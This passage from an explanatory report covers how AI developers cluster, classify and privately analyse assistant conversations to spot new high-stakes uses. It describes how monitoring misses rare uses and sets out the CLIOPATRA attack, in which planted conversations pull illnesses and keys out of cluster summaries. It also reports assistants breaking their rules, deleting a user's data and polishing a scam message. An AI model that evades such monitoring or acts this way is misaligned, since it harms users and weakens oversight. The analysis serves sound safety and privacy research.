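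The naming step can then hide a rare use that has been placed in a larger group. Suppose a group of 1,000 conversations about medicines includes 20, or 2%, about stopping an antidepressant on one's own. Claude names the group after seeing 50 summaries from it, and the chance that none of them comes from those 20 conversations is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Even if one or two appear, Anthropic instructs Claude to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two, so the use can go unnoticed even when every step works as designed.

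Other design choices can also hide new uses. Anthropic now merges groups that fall below its minimum size, so some of the groups it releases combine unrelated activities. Each conversation belongs to only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Because the summaries are supposed to omit proper nouns, a new use that differs from an old one only in the name of a drug or app may look the same.

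One remedy is to filter conversations before clustering them. Clio can check every conversation against a yes-or-no criterion and group only those that meet it, as Anthropic did with conversations about US politics before the 2024 elections. If 2,000 out of 100,000 conversations mention a prescribed medicine, and ten of those are about stopping an antidepressant, filtering for medicines raises the ten from 0.01% of the material to 0.5%. The analyst can then use much smaller groups. But someone first has to suspect that medicines deserve a closer look, which brings back part of the problem clustering was meant to solve.

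### When the label is wrong

A group's name is a model's interpretation, and in safety work it tends to overstate harm. Under Anthropic's naming instructions, groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", because the tool was meant first to reveal real harms. According to Anthropic's guidance, Claude adds to this bias by naming a problem even when it is minor. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence".

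Leading questions make it worse. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers to sit still. A safety team that asked "what risk does this conversation pose?" would get a detailed list of risks even if nearly every conversation was harmless. The team could fix this by allowing the answer "nothing notable", or by using a separate classifier to pick out the worrying conversations before grouping them.

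Bad questions are hard to catch because the researchers see only the finished groups. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers instead practised on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Anthropic found that some questions that worked there gave misleading groups on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

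### Why two months don't line up

Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. The six invented conversations show how this happens. With k = 3 instead of 2, k-means has two equally good answers, each with J = 5. One separates C, the text to the sister, from the other two antidepressant conversations. The other keeps those three together and separates D, the marathon spreadsheet, from the other two running conversations. The starting centres determine which answer k-means returns. An analyst who got the second answer in March and the first in April would see the antidepressant group shrink by a third, although the conversations had not changed. In a real system, the wording of the summaries also varies from run to run, which moves the points.

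Clustering the March and April conversations together avoids this error, because each group then has the same boundary in both months. But the analyst has to recluster when May's data arrives, and the groups may change again. Alternatively, the analyst can keep March's cluster centres and assign each later conversation to the nearest one, which keeps the groups comparable from month to month. The clusters then become a fixed list, however, so a new use is put in an existing group even if it fits poorly.

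*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns new support cases to existing groups, then uses a language model to split, merge and prune groups and describe what has drifted. Building the first set of groups cost about $61, while splitting groups took about 180 model calls and cost 11 cents, so frequent updates are affordable. The record of splits and merges is probably the most useful part for safety work, because analysts can use it to check whether a group grew because more cases came in or because its boundary changed. The method may not work as well for general assistants, since people ask them about much more than customer support.

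### Open versions and a system without embeddings

Outsiders can now run the same kind of analysis on conversations they have access to. In *Show HN*, Phylliida (2025) announced an open version that works with models on a user's own computer, and ran it on about 400,000 conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. *Kura* is another open reproduction of the Clio paper. Clio's accuracy scores don't apply to either version, because a different model may write the summaries and, as the Oxford case shows, the results depend heavily on the quality of the summaries.

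Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) depart furthest from Clio's design in *Calliope*, another Google study. They argue that embeddings are a weak tool for finding new topics, because an embedding model learned to measure similarity before those topics existed. Instead of embeddings and k-means, Calliope uses a language model to write a summary and a few keywords for each text. The system counts the keywords across the whole collection, and the model proposes a list of topics from the most frequent ones. The model then assigns each summary to a topic or marks it as fitting none, and the process repeats within each topic to produce finer ones.

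Calliope gathers the conversations that fit no topic and repeats the process on them alone, which should help find unlisted uses. K-means, by contrast, must put every conversation in some group, however poor the match. Calliope could still miss a rare use if the model assigned it to a familiar topic on the first pass.

Cohen and colleagues tested the descriptions by showing a language model five texts from one group and asking it which of several descriptions matched them. Calliope did much better on this test than Urania, a private variant of Clio built by an overlapping Google team. The two systems did about equally well when the model had to pick out the one text that came from a different group. Calliope's improvement was therefore mainly in naming groups, where Clio's users report some of their worst problems.

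The test collections were short commands, banking questions, tweets, film reviews and news stories from 1987. None contained conversations with an assistant like ChatGPT, and none was used to test whether the system would notice a topic that appeared partway through. Calliope also costs more, about $175 compared with $40 for a collection of over a million short texts, and it handles one fixed batch at a time. Cohen and colleagues say that distinguishing a real new trend from noise in a live stream is an open challenge.

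### What clusters and classifiers are each good for

Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence with classifiers and to use clusters to learn what each category contains. This seems right, because a classifier applies the same definition every month, so its counts are comparable over time as long as the model behind it stays the same. People can also check its results against conversations they labelled themselves. A classifier can also detect a use that is only part of a conversation. The Rutgers researchers, for example, looked for health content beyond a conversation's main subject.

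In practice, clustering and classification work in sequence. For example, an analyst notices a cluster of conversations about stopping antidepressants, writes a definition of that use, and runs a classifier over all the conversations, including those that k-means had put in other clusters. If the developer has kept older conversations, it can run the classifier on those too and see whether the use is new or had gone unnoticed.

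Counting a rare use is still difficult. Suppose 100 conversations in 100,000 concern stopping an antidepressant alone. The classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999. It reports a prevalence of 1.089% of conversations when the truth is 0.1%. With error rates from a hand-labelled sample, the analyst can correct the figure:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

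Here that is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which gives 0.1%. But if the analyst had measured the false-positive rate as 1.05% instead of 1%, the answer would have been 0.04%. For a use this rare, a small error in the measured false-positive rate can shift the estimate by more than the change the developer hopes to detect.

Clusters can also expose faults in a classifier. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the cluster names gave a clue to why. The classifiers wrongly flagged players listing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain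 personal details. They often missed sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbid, when users asked to have it translated.

Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as correct in this comparison. Those ratings had correlated well with human ratings (0.84) on 200 conversations, but that is a small sample for such a wide range of harms. If Claude rated some kind of harm too low, the classifiers' correct detections of it would have looked like false alarms, and the comparison would not have revealed the cases that the classifiers also missed.

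## How private is this analysis, and what does privacy cost?

A model has to read people's conversations before a classifier or a clustering system can count anything. Developers protect privacy mainly by limiting what leaves the system, which can also hide things a safety team would want to know.

### What Clio and OpenAI remove

Clio's 2024 design had four safeguards. The summaries left out identifying details, and each group had to include a minimum number of conversations and accounts. The model that described each group had instructions to omit private information. Another model, called the "auditor", then read the descriptions and removed any group that still revealed something private.

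Tamkin and colleagues counted information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people. The auditor scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Anthropic accepted scores of 3 and above. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries after the first safeguard. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4.

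These figures depend on the accuracy of the auditor, which was both a safeguard and the measuring instrument. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But Anthropic had made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions, so the test is weaker evidence that the auditor catches ordinary details that together point to one person.

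Anthropic also uses a version of Clio to enforce its rules. This version has no minimum group size and no auditor, and its results can be linked to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can read conversations flagged as violations, so the assurance that nobody reads the conversations covers research with Clio but not enforcement.

For its 2025 usage study, OpenAI removed identifying details with an internal tool called Privacy Filter before its classifiers labelled the messages. As a compromise, the classifiers labelled each message with up to ten earlier messages as context. A single message often makes little sense alone, but one label for a whole conversation would mean little because many people keep using the same conversation for different topics.

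As with Clio, privacy makes errors harder to find. Chatterji and colleagues couldn't read ChatGPT messages, so they checked the classifiers against human labels on WildChat. The check covered only 149 conversations, so chance can move an agreement rate near 80% by about six percentage points. The human annotators also often disagreed with one another, and WildChat users may write differently from other ChatGPT users.

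OpenAI added stricter rules for joining chat data to outside information about users' jobs. According to Harvard, an outside vendor held the joined data, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. The United Nations University article *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* adds that the queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

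### Why these safeguards guarantee nothing

A minimum group size can fail to protect privacy when someone combines published numbers. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Anyone can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration, even though the system suppressed that number. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes an identifiable person, group or organisation. A minimum size also doesn't protect people when everyone in a group shares a secret. If all 100 people in a group asked about bankruptcy, anyone who knows that a colleague is in the group knows what the colleague asked about.

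Clio's other safeguards depend on models following instructions. Liu and colleagues point out that instructions may work with one model but fail with its successor. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several safeguards could fail on the same conversation, and say that formal guarantees are hard to provide for a system that produces rich written descriptions.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could exploit this weakness by planting conversations in the data. They attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using 1,000 WildChat conversations and 100 invented medical ones. The attacker knew each invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness from the group descriptions.

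When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right illness in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output. The descriptions revealed the illness in 17% of cases, and the attacker was right in all of them. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the descriptions revealed the illness in 65% of cases, and the attacker was right in nearly all of them. A variant of the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations.

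In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 group descriptions across four families of models revealed the illness, and the auditor rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them its top score, partly on the grounds that age and gender are common information. Claude's summaries had kept the illness in 49% of the invented conversations. The 49% is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 1.5%, because Anthropic tested ordinary conversations and counted only text that its auditor rated as able to identify someone.

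The attack weakened as the sample grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could confidently extract the illness of 26% of targets from a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000.

When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that privacy specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups it was about to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic judged an attack with planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker wouldn't know the study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from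 a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that abusers reportedly already send conversations in bulk. They are right that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because the specialists worked from finished results and had no chance to plant anything. But Anthropic's point about sampling also matters, because an attacker learns nothing about a person whose conversation isn't in the sample. The risk to any one user is therefore probably very small. Kairouz, who works at Google, also helped develop Urania, the main alternative to Clio, so he has some stake in the outcome.

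### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can affect what a developer publishes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness built in. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

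Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.04, including your conversation can make any result at most 1.04 times as likely, apart from δ, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether it was there. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which promises very little.

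Systems meet this limit by adding random noise. For a single count, the noise is typically about √2 ÷ ε, which is 1.4 at ε = 1 and 35 at ε = 0.04. Noise of 35 barely affects a count of 100,000 conversations but can obscure a count of 40. Each further result drawn from the same conversations weakens the privacy guarantee, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. Reusing a result that is already private does not weaken the guarantee further.

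Urania relies on that last property. It groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means and skips any group whose size, after noise is added, is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the group's description from the top keywords alone, so a name typed by a user can't reach that model unless it is on the list.

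### What the noise costs

Using a public dataset of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by their simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The ε values below are totals across the four parts of the system that use differential privacy.

| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply the chance of a result (ignoring δ) | Topics kept |
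|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting, which lost more than 90% of topics, gives a fairly weak privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

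Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were more concise. This result offers little reassurance for safety work because the comparisons used randomly chosen conversations. Most of these would be about common topics, so the loss of rare topics hardly affected the score. Both systems also scored poorly when judged separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

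The noise hinders attackers. Against Clio, the attacker in *CLIOPATRA* was always right when confident. Against Urania, the attacker was right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25 and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50, depending on the model. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at such high values of ε, so most of this protection comes from the noise in practice and might not hold against a better attack.

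Google has since used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. Their aggregate statistics had a combined ε of at most 0.04, which shows that a very large sample can yield useful figures under strong privacy protection. But they dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations and set aside conversations that fitted none of their five categories. Among recreational uses, they kept only groups that matched trends they had already identified, for instance from the press and social media. A safety team looking for uses that aren't yet on any list would want the conversations these steps excluded.

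Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tackle the loss of rare categories directly. Their system, also from Google, publishes a category found in the data only if its noisy count passes this threshold:

threshold = 1 + σ × z

Here σ is the size of the noise, and z rises as δ gets smaller. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, z is 4.75 and the threshold is 48.5. A category with 20 conversations would pass only about 0.2% of the time. To fill the gaps, SHIP has a language model propose missing categories from its general knowledge, then sorts the leftover conversations again. This can bring back a rare use that the model can guess, but probably not one that nobody has thought of. On WildChat, SHIP's output answered factual questions 12.7 percentage points more accurately, on average, than the output of the best earlier private method.

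Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If someone has 50 conversations in the sample, their combined ε can be 50 times as high. An ε of 0.04 would then become 2, and the factor e^ε would rise from 1.04 to 7.4. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

### How large a use can stay hidden

Suppose a developer samples one million conversations and shows only groups of at least 1,000. The smallest use it can see is

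smallest visible share = minimum group size ÷ sample size

which is 0.1%. Now suppose the assistant has 500 million weekly users who each have five conversations a week, or 2.5 billion in total. A use that takes up 0.09% of conversations would put about 900 in the sample and stay hidden, although it accounts for 2.25 million conversations a week. If each person involved has one such conversation a week, that is 2.25 million people. If all five of their conversations are about it, it is 450,000.

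Some high-stakes uses are this rare. If OpenAI sampled a million ChatGPT users and applied the same minimum, the estimated 0.07% who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week wouldn't appear as a group.

More common uses can disappear too. If 3,000 of the sampled conversations are about stopping an antidepressant, and the algorithm splits them into four groups of 750, the developer sees none of them. Requiring a minimum number of accounts can also hide a use that a few people return to many times.

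A larger sample makes rarer kinds of conversation visible. With ten million conversations and the same minimum group size, the smallest visible share falls to 0.01%. Analyzing that many would cost about $4,900 at Clio's 2024 prices, which a large developer could easily afford. But after the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies. If the minimum rises in proportion to the sample, the smallest visible share stays the same.

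Developers can count much rarer uses if they know what to ask about. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations, and requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If Anthropic sampled evenly, the second figure represents at most about five conversations. With so few, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%, even without classifier errors. That is still precise enough to show that the use is rare, but this method can't find uses that nobody thought to look for.

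Anthropic's safety staff can avoid the problem by using the version of Clio without minimums. The problem therefore mostly affects outside researchers, who see only the protected results and can't check whether the company has missed something.

### The dispute over consent

People can object to this analysis even if nothing ever leaks. Someone who tells an assistant about an abusive partner may not know that a model will later summarise and sort the conversation, and having accepted a privacy policy is weak evidence that they know. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of whether group summaries leak identifying details, raises the related danger that people will stop asking sensitive questions. That would most hurt people whose main source of help is an assistant.

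A user also can't consent for the people they mention. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying information about both users and other people in WildChat, a dataset of conversations that users had agreed to share.

Developers answer that undetected harm is worse than the loss of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues argue that tests before release can't anticipate every use, so someone has to look at what people do. They also argue that disclosing a monitoring system is better than building one in secret, and that publishing the findings benefits the public. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) makes a similar case to businesses, some of which have "zero data retention" agreements. It warns that the theft of a customer's login details is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic proposes keeping the data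 needed for misuse checks in cloud storage that the customer controls.

The argument that harm would otherwise go unseen is strongest when developers analyze conversations to find abuse and dangerous failures. Developers also use these conversations to study the economy and improve products, and the argument is weaker for those purposes. A developer could ask for permission separately for each purpose, but a safety system would be of little use if abusers could opt out of it, so there is a better case for letting people refuse research than for letting them refuse all monitoring.

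Consumers currently have less say than businesses. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users about both versions of Clio, including the one linked to accounts, but doesn't mention a way to decline either. Anthropic is more direct with participants in its interview studies, telling them that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

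### What opting out does to the figures

The main choice consumers have is whether to let Anthropic train models on their conversations. Users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans have had this choice since 2025, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years. The choice doesn't cover business plans or the API, which have separate terms.

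Users who don't allow training on their data are sometimes also excluded from usage research, as with OpenAI's Signals. For its 2026 studies with outside researchers, Anthropic took Claude Code conversations only from users who had allowed training, but it doesn't describe the same limit for its Claude.ai samples. The studies excluded business and API customers.

These exclusions distort the results if people with sensitive problems refuse more often. Suppose 1% of all conversations involve suicidal thoughts. If half of those conversations come from people who have opted out, compared with 20% of other conversations, the measured share is

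(1% × 0.5) ÷ (1% × 0.5 + 99% × 0.8) = 0.63%

A developer that relied on this figure would underestimate the use by more than a third. The trend can also be misleading. If a news story about a privacy breach pushed the opt-out rate for these conversations from 50% to 70%, the measured share would fall to 0.38%, even though people were talking about suicide just as often. To correct the figure, the developer would need the opt-out rate among people in crisis, which it can't measure directly without analysing the conversations of people who opted out.

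## How early can a new high-stakes use be noticed?

Noticing a new high-stakes use does little good unless the developer can also build a test before many people depend on that use. The time left over is the lead time:

lead time = T × log₂(s₁ ÷ s₀) − B

Here s₀ is the use's share of conversations when someone notices it, and s₁ is the share at which many people depend on it. T is the time the share takes to double, and B is the time the developer takes to build a test. The logarithm counts the doublings between the two shares. If the lead time is negative, the test won't be ready until after many people depend on the use.

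Suppose a new use becomes visible at 0.1% of conversations, its share doubles every two months, and the developer decides that 1% counts as many people. If a test takes three months to build, the share will have reached 0.1% × 2^1.5, or about 0.28%, by the time the test is ready. The use takes about 6.6 months to grow from 0.1% to 1%, which leaves a lead time of 3.6 months. If the share doubled every two weeks instead, it would pass 1% in less than seven weeks, and the test would be about six weeks late.

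Even if a developer has time to spare, people will have many conversations involving the new use before a test for it is ready. For an assistant with 2.5 billion conversations a week, 0.1% is 2.5 million a week, and about 57 million of these conversations would take place while the developer built the test. Checking only once a month adds to the delay. A use that crosses 0.1% the day after one monthly sample will have reached 0.14% by the next sample and 0.4% by the time the test is ready.

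### How many conversations to sample

If a use makes up a share p of all conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100,000 conversations, this chance reaches 95% when p is 0.003%, or three conversations in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, p has to be at least 3 ÷ n for a 95% chance. Kaur's limit on the harm rate after 520 harmless answers comes from the same arithmetic.

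One case in 100,000 is a poor warning, though, because a clustering system will put it in a larger group where nobody sees it. Suppose an analyst needs 100 similar conversations before they form a group of their own. (Minimum group sizes may require more.)

| Conversations sampled | Share that gives a 95% chance of at least one case | Share that gives a 95% chance of at least 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
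| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.12% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.012% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.0012% |

In each row, the second share is about 40 times the first. A use that doubles every two months takes more than ten months to grow that much. Throughout that time, the sample will probably contain cases that the analyst can't see.

A larger sample is a cheap way to notice a new use earlier. Going from 100,000 conversations to a million lets the analyst detect the use when its share of conversations is a tenth as large, which is 6.6 months earlier in this example. At Clio's 2024 prices, the extra 900,000 conversations would cost about $440. For comparison, OpenAI used at least around 200,000 conversations per model to estimate how often its recent models misbehave in production.

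### Watching for new and growing groups

Reading the results is harder than paying for them. With an average of 150 conversations per group, as in Google's Urania study, a million conversations make about 6,700 groups. Reviewers could read the fastest-growing groups first, but counts also vary by chance. A group that doubles every two months goes from 100 conversations to about 141 in one month. If usage didn't change at all, and each of the 6,700 groups held about 100 conversations, roughly 14 would grow by that much by chance.

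After another month, the group that is really growing reaches about 200, while most of the groups that grew by chance fall back. But waiting uses up a month of the developer's lead time, so for a use that could kill someone, it makes more sense to read all 15 groups straight away.

Anthropic has narrowed the search by watching most closely when new risks seemed likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company had tested for the risks it could think of but knew it couldn't anticipate them all. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio grouped a large sample of them. Safety staff used the groups to adjust safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules.

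Anthropic did much the same with conversations about politics and voting in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most groups of conversations were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Staff checked the suspicious ones with further Clio runs and limited reading, and removed some accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

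These cases show that clustering can help staff find misuse, but they are weak evidence that it gives early warning of new uses. Anthropic's rules already prohibited campaigning, so staff knew to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues also don't say how large the groups were when staff first noticed them, and lead time depends on that size.

A developer knows when it will launch a model and can slow the growth in use by limiting access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Because OpenAI controlled access, use couldn't spread before the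 new evaluations were ready. A developer can't hold back use this way when millions of people find a new purpose for a model they already have.

Developers that rely on fixed categories can easily add an "other" category and ask the model to explain its choice each time it picks that category, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends. An analyst who clustered only those explanations would have far less to read. But like Calliope, this method would miss a new use that the model had put under a familiar label.

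### Measuring how far the whole mix has moved

A developer can also reduce the change in the usage mix to a single number. The total variation distance between two months is

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

where p₁ is the first category's share last month, q₁ is its share this month, and so on. D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. It equals the share of traffic that would have to change category to turn one mix into the other.

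*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses this distance to compare a model's answers under different conditions, but the formula works equally well for kinds of use. A category missing from one month counts as zero for that month, so the calculation can include a new use.

| Kind of use (invented figures) | Last month | This month, if term has started | This month, if a new use has appeared |
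|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Schoolwork | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| General health questions | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Other familiar uses | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| Stopping a medicine without a doctor | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Distance from last month | | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The distance between past and current usage doesn't show whether students have gone back to school or people have begun to stop taking their medicines on their own, so someone still has to look at which categories changed.

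The distance is also too noisy to give early warning. If a developer drew two samples of 100,000 conversations from an unchanged mix with 28 equal categories, chance alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.009. A use that grew from 0.1% to 0.14% of conversations would add about 0.0004. Using finer categories doesn't help, because the noise grows with the number of categories. Garcia-Lorite and Merino estimate the noise by redrawing samples from the data many times and recalculating the distance for each, a method called bootstrapping.

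They also describe an expected loss, which multiplies each outcome's share by a weight for how bad it is and adds the results. If every familiar use in the table has a weight of 1 and stopping a medicine has a weight of 100, the total is 1 last month, stays at 1 when term starts and rises to 2.98 when the new use appears. This works much better than the plain distance, but the developer has to notice the new use before giving it a weight of 100. The plain distance is therefore most useful as a sign that the shares in an old estimate of the overall failure rate need updating.

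### Targeted search

In a targeted search, a classifier that uses little compute picks conversations for a stronger model or a person to examine. OpenAI was doing this by 2023 to train its content filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, someone who labelled 10,000 random prompts would find about four that involved self-harm.

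The team had its latest classifier score a large random sample, then selected some prompts for labelling at random, some from those that scored above a threshold, and some from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times more undesired samples. With a gain that large, 10,000 labels would yield about 88 prompts involving self-harm, but typical gains were smaller.

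Active learning speeds up the search for kinds of content that the developer has already defined. A new use might turn up among the prompts that the classifier is unsure about. But if someone asks for a spreadsheet to plan reducing their antidepressant from 40 mg to zero, the classifier may confidently label the request harmless, and then only the random draw can find it. A developer that dropped the random draw to save money would lose its main protection against uses it didn't anticipate.

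OpenAI has since introduced LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. A logistic classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This takes almost no compute per conversation, whereas a reasoning model has to read the text and work through it. "Recursively" suggests that the reasoning model's judgments help retrain the classifier, which then picks the next batch.

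Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are about stopping an antidepressant on one's own, and that the developer can have a reasoning model read only 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one of them. If a classifier trained on a few examples put 60 of the 100 among its 10,000 highest scores, the reasoning model would find those 60, and the developer could use them to train a better classifier for the next round. The developer could then study the use while it was still too rare to form its own group.

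The loop can't start without those first examples. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for problems without choosing a topic in advance. OpenAI's reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, assess whether the assistant caused it, and cluster the diagnoses. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, it responded to an ambiguous request with an Excel macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data.

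A twofold gain is small compared with the best case for active learning, but this search doesn't need a definition of the harm. It can also succeed by accident. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", it found a conversation in which the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card. The conversation came up because the reasoning model misclassified the pleas in the message as the user's own distress.

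The search will do worst when a bad answer pleases the user. Someone wrongly told that they can safely stop their medicine may leave the conversation relieved. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends looking instead for narrowly defined behaviours in the assistant's replies that could lead to harm, and adding them up across conversations, because psychological harm depends on a person's circumstances and may develop over a long exchange. These behaviours could give an earlier signal than the user's mood, but someone has to define them first.

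### Signals from outside the logs

Surveys, complaints, clinicians' reports, incident databases and news coverage can supply the first examples of a new high-stakes use. A doctor, for instance, may see a patient who became ill after stopping an antidepressant on a chatbot's advice, an outcome that conversation records don't contain. One case can't show how common the use is, but it can guide a targeted search for similar ones.

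User complaints and incident reports can be slow to reveal a problem. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports on 36 interviews with people who use language models. Interviewees ran into practical failures, such as made-up answers, early and often, but usually recognised lost skills and growing reliance only in retrospect. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore hear about made-up answers long before dependence. *CENTRY* (2026) adds that some incidents go unnoticed, that fewer are formally reported than noticed, and that users may lack the conversation records they need to understand what went wrong.

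Developers rarely publish when they first noticed a use, so outsiders can't put the signals in a strict order, but the published cases suggest a rough pattern. Coordinated abuse showed up first in logs. For instance, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords on one topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. OpenAI's own staff were the first to see the failures of its long-running model.

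The public learned of the best-known harms to individual users from people outside the AI companies. *CENTRY* cites reports of serious alleged harms linked to the companion app Character.AI, including a death, though the reports don't establish that the chatbot caused them. It also cites outside researchers who found that some of Microsoft Copilot's answers about medication could cause serious harm. The differences Sheahan's method found between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched what users had already posted on social media. This is good evidence that the method is accurate, but it doesn't show that the method can detect changes before users do.

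The pattern may partly reflect who reports each case, since developers write about problems they caught and journalists write about problems developers missed. But a real difference is also plausible, because coordinated abuse produces many similar conversations, which clustering handles well, while a user's injury happens after the conversation ends.

### Seasons and other false alarms

Counting every flagged response separately can make a problem look larger than it is. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used a chatbot. The detector flagged about two in five responses, but many flags repeated a concern from a few turns earlier. Merging those repeats reduced 1,371 flags in the first week to 965 separate episodes. Longer conversations could therefore produce more flags, and a developer that counted only raw flags could mistake the increase for a growing danger.

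Even the merged episodes covered 30% of responses, because the detector also looked for common reliability problems. When participants rated warnings, they usually found them useful, so the warnings weren't simply errors. But a signal that appears in nearly a third of responses can't help anyone spot a use that makes up 0.01% of conversations.

Seasons and events cause other false alarms. In the Rutgers University panel, schoolwork rises and falls with the school calendar, sports questions with big games, and political questions with the news. A developer that compared September with July would find schoolwork among its fastest-growing uses every year.

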